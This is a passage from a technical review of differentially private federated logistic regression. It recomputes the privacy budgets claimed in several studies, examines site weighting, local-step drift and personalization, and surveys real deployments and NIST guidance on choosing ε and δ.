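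The other comparisons show small gaps. *Federated Logistic Regression with Enhanced Privacy* uses 8,000 sensor readings to predict whether a room is occupied. Accuracy was 99.11% with the readings divided among 100 sites and no noise added, and 99.15% with centralised training. Das and colleagues predicted changes in knee and hip pain in five Danish regions. Their federated and centralised linear regressions both explained 34% of the variance, and the regional models explained 32%.

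The gap is larger in the HIV study. In distinguishing infected from uninfected participants, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.692 with centralised training, 0.647 with federated training and 0.560 when each city trained alone. Averaging gradients after every step would have exactly matched a centralised fit of the same loss, so the gap must come from other differences in training. Each city took up to 20 local steps per round and gave its infected participants extra weight based on its own infection rate. The federated models also used focal loss, a version of log loss that gives more weight to badly predicted records. The split into training and test data also seems to have favoured the centralised model, whose AUROC averaged only 0.664 over ten other splits.

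### Small losses and doubtful values of ε

Sadilek and colleagues also trained with noise, using 12 features to predict the survival of 299 heart failure patients, with each patient as a client. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average AUC was 0.85 without noise and 0.83 when the server added noise (stated ε = 0.165, δ = 10⁻⁵).

Such a small loss is hard to reconcile with such a small ε. Under exact Gaussian accounting, that ε allows a μ of only 0.052. Suppose all 299 patients take part in every round, feature vectors have length 1, and the guarantee covers only adding or removing a patient. The gradient averaged over the whole run would then contain noise of about 0.065 on each of 13 coordinates. If the features vary equally, even a feature whose correlation with survival is 0.5 contributes at most 0.07 to the gradient. Noise of this size should have hidden most of the signal.

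The AUC was also 0.83 when each patient's own device added the noise, but the ε of 1.36 stated for that version covers a single round. By basic composition, the total ε for a patient who took part in ten rounds would be up to 13.6.

*Secure and Differentially Private Logistic Regression for Horizontally Distributed Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC within 1% of the noise-free model's. One of its two datasets has 4,000 intensive care patients and roughly 190 features. In each of 50 rounds, every site adds a share of the noise to its gradient and encrypts the result, and a server sums the encrypted gradients. If the noise in the sum were correct, the model would match centralised training with noise. The stated ε covers the whole run and is divided equally among the rounds.

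However, the algorithm adds far too little noise for that ε. The privacy proof uses a loss averaged over n records, for which b/n is the right amount of noise. But the algorithm adds b/n to a gradient summed over those records, which is n times as large. With 3,200 training records, the noise is 3,200 times too small. As written, the algorithm also draws b only once and uses it in every round, even though the sites see each new model. In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, subtracting one model update from the next cancels the noise, so no finite ε holds. Kim and colleagues' result is best read as the accuracy of a model with almost no noise.

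In *Federated Logistic Regression with Enhanced Privacy*, accuracy was 97.7% at ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, compared with 99.1% without noise, using 18 coefficients and 100 sites with 80 records each. The noise does match the stated sensitivity, apart from the feature-scaling problem mentioned earlier. The method is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which uses a penalty to keep each site's coefficients close to the shared model.

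The ε of 0.9 covers only one of 100 rounds. Basic composition gives ε = 90 and δ = 1 for the whole run, which is no guarantee. Exact accounting gives a better result. The noise is 3.45 times the sensitivity, so the Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ is √100/3.45 = 2.9, which corresponds to an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.01, or 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For sites with 80 records, δ should be far below 1/80, so 0.01 is also too large.

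Accuracy depended strongly on the number of records per site. At the same stated ε, accuracy matched the noise-free result with 50 sites of 160 records each and fell to 95.1% with 200 sites of 40 records each. The paper's noisy gradient descent baseline reached 89.9% with 100 sites. The paper includes no noise-free version of this baseline, which used a step size of 0.1, so slow training may explain much of its lost accuracy.

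Tian and colleagues found much larger losses, but for a neural network rather than logistic regression. Their three hospitals had 371, 58 and 24 training patients. Without noise, the AUC was 0.903 with centralised training and 0.890 with federated training. With noise, it fell to 0.792 at a stated ε of 10, 0.682 at 5 and 0.638 at 1.

These values of ε have no valid basis because Tian and colleagues do not clip a hospital's update, so nothing limits how far one patient could change it. They set the sensitivity to the sum of the absolute values in the update, divided by the square root of the hospital's number of patients. This formula makes the noise grow with the number of parameters. At the largest hospital and ε = 10, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.16 times the average parameter change for a model with 30 parameters, but 16 times for one with 3,000. A logistic regression with few parameters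 might therefore have lost much less accuracy under the same formula, but it would still have had no valid privacy guarantee.

### A study that counts the whole run

Rahman and colleagues train a logistic regression with 52 coefficients on data from 1,427 men who have sex with men, with 59 to 127 in each city. In each of 30 rounds, every city makes three passes over its records in random batches of about 30, clips each record's gradient to length 1 and adds noise to each batch's gradient. The privacy loss is added up over all local steps and rounds, separately for each city. The table shows the average AUC of five runs on 2,358 other participants. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping bound, and ε is for the least protected city at δ = 10⁻⁵.

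| Noise multiplier | ε for the whole run | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | None | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 224 | 0.668 | 0.650 |
| 0.8 | 93 | 0.663 | 0.650 |
| 1.2 | 47 | 0.652 | 0.647 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| 4.4 | 8 | Not tested | 0.553 |
| 7.9 | 4 | Not tested | 0.524 |
| 27.3 | 1 | Not tested | 0.523 |

Bucharest is the least protected city because it has only 59 records and uses about half of them in every step. Its 180 steps with a noise multiplier of 2 give an ε of about 21 under the Gaussian approximation by Dong and colleagues, close to the stated 22. This ε covers adding or removing a record, but not the privacy loss from the class weights, the feature averages used for scaling or the step size, which Rahman and colleagues derived from participants' records without adding noise.

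Logistic regression lost only 0.009 at ε = 93 and 0.041 at ε = 22, but neither ε usefully limits a worst-case attacker. At ε = 8, the network did no better than networks trained in single cities. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the study did not achieve both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy guarantee. Logistic regression probably could not achieve both either, but the study did not test it below ε = 22.

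The small size of the sites is a major reason ε is as high as 93. With the same noise multiplier of 0.8 and the same training schedule, ε would be 20 for a site with 1,000 records and 5.2 for a site with 10,000.

### When noise seems to help

Several noisy models did better than a model without noise. In the HIV study, the network at ε = 93 had an AUC of 0.650, while the best-tuned federated network without noise or clipping had 0.628 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.039). Clipping without noise gave 0.651, so the improvement came from clipping rather than the noise.

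The class weights may explain why clipping helped. In Vilnius, where only 4 of 92 training participants were infected, each infected participant counted 22 times as much as an uninfected one. In Bucharest the factor was 2.3. The 51 scaled features give a typical participant a feature vector of length 7, so most gradients are longer than 1 at the start of training. Clipping shortens these gradients to the same length, which largely removes the extra weights. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

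Poor tuning can also make noise look harmless. With a step size of 0.005, the network had an AUC of about 0.53 at every noise level, including zero. Training had barely changed the network, so the noise had little to damage. At an ε of 93, increasing the step size to 0.2 raised the AUC to 0.65. Rahman and colleagues had at first blamed differential privacy for the lower AUC.

A noisy model can also beat an older baseline if its designers have improved the model in some other way. In the heart failure study, the noisy model's AUC of 0.83 was slightly higher than the 0.82 in the original publication. However, Sadilek and colleagues had added a penalty to the model, which raised the AUC to 0.85 without noise, so the noise lowered it from 0.85 to 0.83.

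Das and colleagues predicted physical inactivity in 27 countries with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The federated forest, with a stated ε of 1, had a higher AUC than the centralised one (0.71 against 0.66) but lower accuracy (78% against 84%). The study didn't include a federated forest without noise, so we can't tell whether noise contributed to either difference.

Small test sets add random variation. Tian and colleagues tested on 195 patients, of whom 57 developed sepsis. With a sample that small, an AUC of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.03, more than twice the gap between their federated and centralised models. Adding noise at ε = 10 raised the share of sepsis cases found from 56% to 77%, but the model also flagged 91 patients instead of 42, and false alarms rose from 10 to 47.

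### What the overall figures hide

A hospital that tells patients their risk needs calibrated predictions, meaning that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding 1 to the intercept leaves the AUC unchanged but raises a predicted risk of 5% to 12.5% and one of 20% to 40%.

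Rahman and colleagues measured calibration only for centralised models. Their logistic regression had a Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, of 0.216. Lower is better, and predicting the overall infection rate of 10.6% for everyone would have scored 0.095. The model ranked participants better than chance but greatly overstated their risk, probably because its class weights made infection count as if it were as common as non-infection. This model had no added noise, but the federated models also used class weights, so their probabilities would need recalibration too.

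The room occupancy experiments suggest that noise can damage predicted probabilities more than classifications. With 200 sites and ε = 0.5 per update, accuracy was still 95.0%, but the average log loss was 0.65, compared with 0.047 without noise. Predicting 50% for every reading would give 0.69. The 0.65 figure overstates the damage to the shared model because the paper computes it from each site's own noisy coefficients, before averaging reduces the noise.

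Rare outcomes make accuracy misleading. In the HIV test data, labelling everyone uninfected would be right 89.4% of the time but would find no infections. The sepsis model at ε = 10 was right for 69.2% of patients, while predicting no sepsis for everyone would have been right for 70.8%.

Results can also vary widely between training runs, and an average can hide this. At ε = 8, the HIV network found between 12% and 73% of infections across five runs that differed only in their random draws. At ε = 4, the range was 8% to 92%. At ε between 47 and 224, the highest and lowest results differed by at most 15 percentage points. Hospitals with a fixed privacy budget would train only once, so they could not choose the best of five runs.

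Small patient groups can lose the most. Suppose the five hospitals from the earlier example add a diagnosis that 1% of their 10,000 patients have, coded as 0.2 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. If predicted risks are near 50%, the curvature for its coefficient is 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0001. In a long run without a penalty, the noise error in these patients' log-odds is

0.2 × (0.0118/√50) / 0.0001 = 3.3,

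while the sampling error is only 0.2. For a diagnosis that 10% of patients have, the errors are 0.33 and 0.06. A group one-tenth the size therefore has ten times the noise error but only about three times the sampling error. A penalty or a short run prevents such large errors by keeping the coefficient close to zero, but then the model ignores the diagnosis. In either case the overall AUC may hardly change, because 99% of patients don't have the diagnosis.

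The HIV study looked for unequal effects between cities but could not detect any. At ε = 93, the network found 78% of infections in Brussels and 31% in Bucharest. The gap between the best and worst cities was 48 percentage points with noise and 47 without it. Four cities had fewer than ten infected test participants, so many of the estimates are very uncertain. Noise also had almost no effect on overall accuracy at that ε, so the comparison can't show how a stricter privacy budget would affect small cities.

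### Where the loss is small

All the studies in this table state ε for one record. "Recomputed ε" covers the whole training run.

| Study | Records (sites) | Parameters | Stated ε | Recomputed ε | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadilek and colleagues, heart failure | 299 (299) | 13 | 0.165 | Probably much higher | AUC 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Kim and colleagues, intensive care | 4,000 (5 to 1,000) | About 190 | Up to 1 | No finite value | AUC changes by less than 1% |
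| *Federated Logistic Regression with Enhanced Privacy*, room occupancy | 8,000 (100) | 18 | 0.9 | 10 at δ = 0.01 | Accuracy 99.1% to 97.7% |
| Tian and colleagues, sepsis (neural network) | 453 (3) | Neural network | 1 to 10 | No finite value | AUC 0.89 to 0.64–0.79 |
| Rahman and colleagues, HIV | 1,427 (13) | 52 | 22 to 224 | 22 to 224 | AUC 0.672 to 0.631–0.668 |
| Rahman and colleagues, HIV (neural network) | 1,427 (13) | 9,857 | 8 | 8 | AUC 0.651 to 0.553 |

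These experiments show that sites with around 100 records or fewer are too small for a strict privacy guarantee on a model with dozens of coefficients, unless the sites hide their individual updates. None of them shows a small accuracy loss for logistic regression when ε is near 1 for the whole run.

The earlier error calculation gives a rough idea of how many records would be enough. Under its assumptions, which include equal curvature in every direction, noise with record-level privacy at each site raises the average log loss by about

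8d² / (n²Nμ²).

This is 0.0025 for the five hospitals at ε = 1, as before. An increase of 0.005 is a quarter of what a feature with a correlation of 0.2 contributes. If hospitals accept that increase, n√N must be at least 150d for ε = 1 and 24d for ε = 8, at δ = 10⁻⁵. Ten hospitals with 30 coefficients would each need about 1,400 records at ε = 1. Rare outcomes and correlated features raise these numbers.

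By this rule, the 13 cities in the HIV study could fit only 2 coefficients at ε = 1 and 16 at ε = 8, far fewer than the 52 in their model. If secure aggregation hid the separate updates, the total number of records would replace n√N in the rule. The limits would then rise to 9 and 59, and the second is only just enough for all 52. Bao and colleagues used secure aggregation and mostly larger sites, and their losses of 1 to 3 percentage points are consistent with this estimate.

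## What changes when the sites differ or train for longer between rounds?

The 13 cities in the HIV study all used the same noise multiplier, so the smallest city had the weakest guarantee. For every site to have the same ε, the smallest must add the most noise. One patient makes up ten times as large a share of the average at a clinic with 200 records as at a hospital with 2,000, so the clinic needs ten times the noise. For 50 rounds at ε = 1, the clinic needs σ = 0.264 and the hospital needs σ = 0.0264.

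If such a clinic joins four of the hospitals and all five sites have equal weight, the noise in the average rises from 0.0132 to 0.0538. Weighting by records works better, because the clinic's weight is then a tenth of a hospital's, which exactly offsets its tenfold noise. But the clinic still adds as much noise to the average as a hospital does, with only a tenth as many records. With this weighting, adding 20 clinics to the four hospitals raises the number of records from 8,000 to 12,000, but also raises the noise from 0.0132 to 0.0215.

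A strict privacy budget has the same effect as a small dataset. A hospital that chooses ε = 0.1 needs about eight times as much noise as it would at ε = 1. If one of five equal hospitals does this, the noise in their average rises from 0.0118 to about 0.045, and the other four would do better without that hospital.

### Weights that account for the noise

The noise variance in a weighted average is the sum of w_k²σ_k², where w_k is the weight of site k and the weights add up to 1. This sum is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ_k², which makes w_kσ_k² the same at every site. If two sites had different values, moving a little weight from the site with the larger value to the other would reduce the sum. Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, also base the best weights on the noise variances. They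 point out that the variances depend on batch size and number of records as well as on ε, so earlier algorithms that weight sites in proportion to ε are suboptimal.

For full-batch gradients, σ_k is proportional to 1/(n_kμ_k), where μ_k is the site's Gaussian privacy parameter. The weights that minimise noise are then proportional to n_k²μ_k². They give a hospital 100 times the weight of a clinic, which is slightly too much, because they ignore sampling error. Under the assumptions of the earlier error calculation, a site's own fit has a total error variance proportional to

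1/n_k + 16d/(n_k²μ_k²),

where the first term is sampling error and the second is noise. The best weights are proportional to the inverse of this sum. With 21 coefficients and ε = 1, a hospital gets 73 times the weight of a clinic.

Li and colleagues weight each site in their federated linear regression by its effective number of records, which comes from their error bound. Here that number is the smaller of b and b²ε²/d, where b is the number of records the site uses in one round. The rule leaves out constants, so it penalises small sites less. Their algorithm uses each record only once and sets half the records aside for choosing similar sites. Over ten rounds, a hospital would have b = 100 and a clinic b = 10, which gives weights of 100 and 4.8.

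The table applies these weights to the noisy gradient method for four hospitals and 20 clinics at ε = 1.

| Weighting | Hospital's weight relative to a clinic's | Error in one coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals only | – | 0.187 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.597 |
| By records | 10 | 0.269 |
| Linear regression rule, ten rounds | 21 | 0.204 |
| By noise alone | 100 | 0.182 |
| By noise and sampling error | 73 | 0.181 |

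With the best weights, including the clinics reduces the hospitals' error by only 3%. The clinics gain far more, since a clinic that trained alone with noise would have an error of 3.2.

These weights also change whose patients the model fits. Suppose 30% of the hospitals' patients and 50% of the clinics' patients have complications. An intercept-only model would predict a 37% risk with record weights, which is the pooled rate, but 31% with the weights in the last row. Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami (2021), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, face the same conflict when they give more weight to participants with looser budgets. They note that the right weight also depends on how much the groups' data differ, which is harder to quantify.

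Lowy and Razaviyayn extend their error bounds to unequal sites, giving every site's loss equal weight. If all sites take part, the privacy term in the bound depends on the average of 1/(n_kε_k)², where n_k is the number of records at site k and ε_k is its privacy parameter. A clinic with a tenth as many records as a hospital and the same ε therefore adds 100 times as much to this term.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues warn that if the server weights sites by ε, a site could overstate its ε to gain influence over the model, or a higher payment if the server pays for data. In logistic regression, the server can check the noise directly, because late in training a hospital's successive updates differ almost only by their noise. A few dozen updates of 21 coordinates are enough to estimate σ to within several per cent.

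Secure aggregation changes the best weights because the noise in the sum then protects the records at every site. A record at site k can move the weighted average by at most 2w_k/n_k, so weights proportional to n_kμ_k use up every site's privacy budget exactly. Small sites with the same ε as larger ones no longer need a penalty for their size, and a site with a stricter budget only needs a smaller weight.

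### How local steps pull the models apart

Differences between populations matter more when sites take several local steps per round. In the earlier intercept-only example, with complication rates of 10% and 50%, averaging gradients gave the pooled rate of 30% and averaging fully trained models gave 25%. With ten local steps of size 1 per round, the shared model settles at 27.8%. More rounds or more patients would not remove this error, because each hospital's local steps move the model towards that hospital's own rate, and the opposing changes cancel at 27.8% rather than 30%.

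Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, correct the drift with control variates. Each site stores an estimate c_k of its own average gradient, and the server stores the average c of these estimates. A local step then uses

gradient − c_k + c

instead of the gradient alone. At the pooled solution of 30%, the first hospital's gradient is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the second's is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the control variates have the same values, c is zero and both corrected gradients are zero, so neither hospital moves away from the right answer.

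Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021) add noise to this method in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*. Each site clips its records' gradients, adds noise at every local step, and sets its control variate c_k to the average of the noisy gradients from the round. This averaging is post-processing, so the control variates use no additional privacy budget. In another version of the original method, each site computes a fresh gradient at the server's model, and that gradient would need its own noise.

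The old noise in the correction mostly cancels. If all sites take part with equal weight, the terms c − c_k sum to zero across sites, so their noise affects the average only indirectly, by changing the points at which sites compute later gradients.

For convex losses, Noble and colleagues prove an error bound for noisy federated averaging that includes terms for how much the sites' gradients differ. The bound for their corrected method drops these terms and keeps the same privacy term. In experiments with logistic regression, the corrected method clearly did better when the data differed between sites, and its lead grew with the number of local steps. One of the experiments used handwritten letters and digits at 40 sites with 2,500 records each, at ε = 11.4.

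Another experiment held ε at 3 and varied the number of local steps. It used simulated data with ten classes at 100 very different sites, five of which took part in each round. More local steps left room for fewer rounds:

| Local steps per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 488 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 428 | 43.5% |
| 20 | 324 | 42.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 21.8% |

The ε of 3 applies only to outsiders who see the shared models. The server receives each site's updates and can identify which sites took part. By the paper's approximate formula, the ε for the server is about 45 times as large, or roughly 130. Hospitals that don't trust the server would need far more noise, so these accuracies don't apply to them.

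In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Drift Control*, Chang, Seif and Tandon (2022) analyse the same correction with noise that can differ between sites and local steps. They propose reducing the noise as training proceeds. For logistic regression with a penalty, this fits the earlier finding that later steps partly remove early noise.

### One noisy step per round, or many?

With one step per round, there is no drift to correct. Lowy and Razaviyayn compared taking one noisy step per round with taking many noisy local steps, over 35 rounds. In their main test, a logistic regression classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Each of 25 sites held images of one odd digit and one even digit, with 1,238 training records and 50 features. One noisy step per round did better than many at most privacy levels. At ε of 12 or more, it also beat local training without noise.

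The gap was larger in a softmax regression that sorted people into seven obesity levels, where one step per round was 10 to 30 percentage points better at every ε from 0.5 to 9. In a linear regression of medical costs, one step was usually better, but local training sometimes did better at ε near 3.

The extra noise in local training doesn't explain these results well. In the single-step method, a site averages the gradients of K records and adds noise once. In local training, it takes K steps with one record each, and the noise in each step has K times the variance. Over the K steps, the total noise has K times the standard deviation of the single step's noise. If the local steps are small, the total gradient is also K times as large, so the ratio of noise to gradient is the same.

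Drift is the more likely cause. In the obesity data, each site held people with only one obesity level, so a site that trained alone would learn to predict that level for everyone. In the digit data, K was about 440 at ε = 18, which gave each local model plenty of time to specialise in its own two digits. Noise-free local training lost too, which also suggests drift.

Heikkilä (2024, revised 2025) reached the opposite conclusion in experiments with few rounds. One experiment fitted a logistic model to US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 51 sites were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, which differed in size and population. After ten rounds, the model was about 4 percentage points more accurate when sites took about 20 local steps per round than when they took one. In both cases, each step used 5% of a site's records on average.

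In a second test, ten sites with similar data trained a linear classifier on image features. They needed roughly ten times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy with one local step per round as with about 19 local steps.

The number of rounds explains much of the disagreement. In the five-hospital example, a step of size 4 removes about 5% of the distance to the minimum. Ten rounds with one step each would leave 61% of the initial distance, and 35 rounds would leave 18%. With twenty local steps per round, almost none of the distance would remain after ten rounds, apart from the error caused by drift and noise. When training is this short, stopping before the model converges reduces accuracy more than drift does.

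Whether more steps help also depends on the trust model. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's experiments, each site's noise must be enough by itself to protect its patients' privacy. Heikkilä assumes secure aggregation, which lets 51 equal sites each add about a seventh as much noise. With less noise, slow progress in training becomes the main source of error, and more steps can reduce that error.

The two studies also tuned their methods differently. Lowy and Razaviyayn tried a range of step sizes for each method but always gave the local method one record per step. Heikkilä tuned the settings separately for one step and for many, with 50 trial runs for each, and used larger batches. Neither study counted the privacy loss from tuning.

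Five hospitals that can run 50 rounds should therefore take one step per round on all their records. If only ten rounds are possible because each needs staff time or a demanding protocol, several local steps per round may be worth the drift they cause.

### Does every site's noise count at every local step?

Local steps are practical under secure aggregation only if they don't need too much noise. Noise based on the usual bound for a site's update would grow in proportion to K, the number of local steps.

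Heikkilä argues that the noise only needs to grow with √K, where K is the number of local steps. If the sites added up their noisy gradients after every local step and published each total, one record could change one site's gradient in each total, and the noise of all N sites would protect that record. The ordinary composition rules would then give the privacy loss for K such totals. Each site actually adds up its own K noisy gradients first, and the protocol then adds up the results across sites. The final sum equals the sum of the K hypothetical totals, so by post-processing it should reveal no more than they would.

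The theorem assumes that no record is at two sites, all sites are honest, and all sites take the same number of steps with the same step size and clipping bound. The noise must come from a family such as Gaussian or Skellam, for which the sum of independent draws has a known distribution. Heikkilä relaxes some of these conditions. For example, a site that takes twice as many steps with half the clipping bound can count each pair of steps as one.

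However, the proof has a gap. It treats the local model at each step as a fixed input that doesn't affect the guarantee, but that model depends on the patient's record and on the site's own earlier noise, and the imagined totals don't reveal it. The composition rules don't cover hidden intermediate results like this.

The following case breaks the claimed guarantee. Suppose only one patient at hospital A has a certain diagnosis, while it is common at the other four hospitals. Each site takes 20 local steps:

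- At A, the patient's gradient pushes the coefficient for this diagnosis in the same direction every time, so the total effect is 20 times that of one step. No other patient there pulls the coefficient back, so the noise of all 20 steps remains. Its variance is 20, taking the noise variance of one step as 1.
- At the other hospitals, each step pulls the coefficient back towards the local minimum. With a suitable step size, this removes all earlier noise, and only the last step's noise remains, with a variance of 1 at each hospital.

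The noise in the sum has a variance of 24, but the theorem is based on a variance of 5 × 20 = 100. The patient's effect is therefore 20/√24 = 4.1 times the standard deviation of the noise (in units of the one-step ratio) instead of 20/√100 = 2. If the hospitals had set the noise for ε = 1 and this happened in every round, the actual ε would be about 2.2.

The claim does hold for a quadratic loss with the same curvature at every site, because local training then weakens a patient's earlier influence and everyone's earlier noise at the same rate. Each site's own noise always gives a valid but weaker guarantee. In the income experiment, though, the sites that took many steps may have protected their records less than the stated ε implies. Noble and colleagues' guarantee against outsiders appears to rest on the same reasoning, but their weaker guarantee against the server doesn't. The problem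 doesn't arise with a single local step per round, because there is no hidden local model.

### When should a site keep its own model?

If populations differ enough, no single model suits every hospital. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies a compromise in which each site trains its own model w_k with an added penalty (γ/2)‖w_k − w̄‖², where w̄ is the average of all sites' models. Every site trains alone when γ = 0, and a larger γ pulls the models together.

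They derive the best γ for a simple problem in which each site estimates a mean. Let V be the error variance of a site's own estimate, including privacy noise, and let τ² be the variance of the true values between sites. Then the best γ is V/τ². The expected squared errors for a site are:

- V if it trains alone;
- V/N + (1 − 1/N)τ² if all sites use the average;
- V(V + Nτ²) / (N(V + τ²)) with the best γ.

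Joining fully is better than training alone exactly when V is larger than τ². Noise increases V but doesn't change the differences between populations, so it makes joining more likely to be the better choice.

The table applies these formulas to one coefficient in the five-hospital example, where a hospital's own error is 0.205 without noise and 0.374 with noise at ε = 1.

| Spread between hospitals (τ) | Noise | Alone | Fully joined | Best γ |
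|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Without | 0.205 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | With | 0.374 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 | Without | 0.205 | 0.284 | 0.177 |
| 0.3 | With | 0.374 | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| 1.0 | Without | 0.205 | 0.899 | 0.202 |
| 1.0 | With | 0.374 | 0.910 | 0.355 |

At a spread of 0.3, noise changes whether training alone or joining fully is better. A weighted average of the two is better than either, and the weight on a hospital's own estimate falls from 75% without noise to 51% with it. Hospitals can share one model at a spread of 0.1, but gain little from each other at 1.0. A clinic with 200 records, whose own error is 3.2, should rely almost entirely on the others at all three spreads.

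Liu and colleagues saw the same reversal in a linear classifier that recognised types of vehicle from roadside sensors at 23 sites. Without noise, training alone did better than federated averaging, but averaging could do better once noise was added. The compromise did better than both at ε = 0.5. Under very strict privacy, it could do worse than federated averaging, because the large penalty it then needed dominated the gradient steps.

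Another common approach, training a shared model and then training it further at each site, helped less than expected. Once a site trains alone, averaging across sites no longer reduces the noise in its steps.

In these comparisons, a hospital's own model must also be differentially private, for example because outsiders will see its predictions, so joining causes no extra privacy loss. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can instead combine its own noise-free fit with the other hospitals' noisy average. At a spread of 0.3, the best combination has an error of 0.181, compared with 0.205 for the hospital alone. But the hospital's own patients then have no formal protection against people who can query the combined model.

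Li and colleagues let a site choose its partners instead. The site compares its noisy coefficients with those of every other site, and pools only with sites where the difference is less than a constant multiple of the expected error of its own fit. They prove that this is never much worse than training alone, if the remaining sites are different enough to detect. Such differences are hard to detect with small datasets. In the five-hospital example at ε = 1, sampling error and privacy noise alone would put the coefficient vectors of two hospitals with identical populations about 2.4 apart.

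The best γ is also difficult to find privately, because τ isn't known in advance. In simulations of the mean problem, Liu and colleagues tried ten values of γ on average, using a selection method designed to limit the privacy loss. The extra noise from tuning sometimes outweighed the benefit of the compromise, and sites would have done better to skip tuning and either train alone or join fully.

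## How is the method deployed and checked in practice?

No network of hospitals or banks appears to have published evidence that it routinely fits a logistic regression with differentially private noise in every round. Institutions do train models together, but public accounts mostly describe them protecting data through contracts, access control and approval procedures. The best-documented production system with a differential privacy guarantee trains on data from phones.

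### Deployments, pilots and experiments

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes how Google trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the server's operator can't read. A policy attached to each upload limits which programs may process it, and outsiders can inspect the permitted programs in a public log. Google reports faster training and better accuracy than with its previous system, at smaller privacy budgets.

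Hospitals could use the same design to get the accuracy of central differential privacy. In the five-hospital example, the noise in the average would fall from 0.0118 to 0.0053. But encrypted records would then leave the hospitals, and many hospitals join a federation to keep their records on site.

Canada's national platform is still in development. According to the Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (October 2026), a central hub lists which tables each hospital holds, with record counts and date ranges. Researchers need each hospital's approval before sending a model to its data. By the platform's own account, a federated design can't guarantee privacy by itself.

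*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) reports a pilot in which a hospital and two peers trained a model to predict readmissions. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for a model trained at one hospital. The platform adds noise to aggregate reporting queries, at ε = 2.0. For training, it relies on keeping records local.

Other studies are experiments. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) tested federated training for 25 donation centres in England, and the model improved at 24 of them. The researchers also trained a model on the pooled records, which they say governance rules would prevent in practice. The sepsis and heart disease studies described earlier did add noise at the sites, but Tertulino and colleagues list validation in real hospital record systems as future work.

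### Why institutions make little use of the research

Between May and September 2025, Kevin Kuo, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 21 people for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. Ten worked for companies or groups that provide federated learning platforms, seven were researchers, and four came from organisations that own data. Eleven discussed systems in production. Kuo, Yadav and Smith also counted how often the 200 most-cited papers on the subject mentioned each of 12 challenges, and compared this with the interviews.

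The papers concentrated on reducing communication and handling differences between sites' data. Few interviewees considered communication a major problem, and the interviewees worried more about privacy law, unfamiliarity with the technology, and whether partners with little data would benefit unfairly. Kuo and colleagues suggest three reasons for the mismatch: applications vary widely, hospitals and public agencies have less money for research than technology companies, and researchers assume that methods designed for phones will also suit institutions.

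All the interviewees' projects relied on legal contracts, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. Some interviewees said their projects didn't need differential privacy or encryption. Finance seems to lag behind healthcare. One interviewee with a production system at a financial firm had matched data formats only within the firm. A researcher whose project had failed expected two large banks to take the first major step.

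The interviewees are anonymous and few, so the study can't show what share of networks use noise. It does explain why a network might not use it, because there is much less reason to hide updates from the server when everyone trusts the coordinator. But the coordinator can still be breached, and the finished model can still reveal information about patients.

Advocates of federated learning acknowledge many of these obstacles. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, argues that larger samples can make models more accurate and general, but lists operational complexity and privacy risks among the drawbacks. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* treats the obstacles as an engineering problem and proposes version control, audit logs, monitoring at each site and a way to return to an earlier model.

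NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* more optimistically says that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy is easy to manage for logistic regression. This is plausible for large sites, but one interviewee in the Carnegie Mellon study described datasets of dozens to perhaps low hundreds of records per institution. By the rough rule derived earlier, ten sites with 200 records each could fit only about four coefficients at ε = 1, unless they hid their individual updates.

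### Choosing ε and δ

In a draft of its guidelines, NIST (2023) described an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that values near the top of this range don't always protect people. When NIST published the final version in 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

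According to the draft, the choice of protected unit is in many ways more important to people's privacy than the value of ε. Its default unit is all of one person's data, which for hospitals means protecting a patient rather than a visit. A patient with diabetes may have 20 visits that all record the disease, so hiding any one of them does not hide the diagnosis.

The draft describes a δ of 10⁻⁵ as reasonable in most cases. But δ should be far below one divided by the number of records, so a hospital with a million patients needs a value well below 10⁻⁶. The reported ε also depends on δ. In one of NIST's examples, the same noise gives ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. NIST therefore advises organisations to publish the original privacy parameters too. The five hospitals could publish μ = 0.268, along with the clipping bound, the noise level and the number of rounds, so that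 anyone could recalculate ε.

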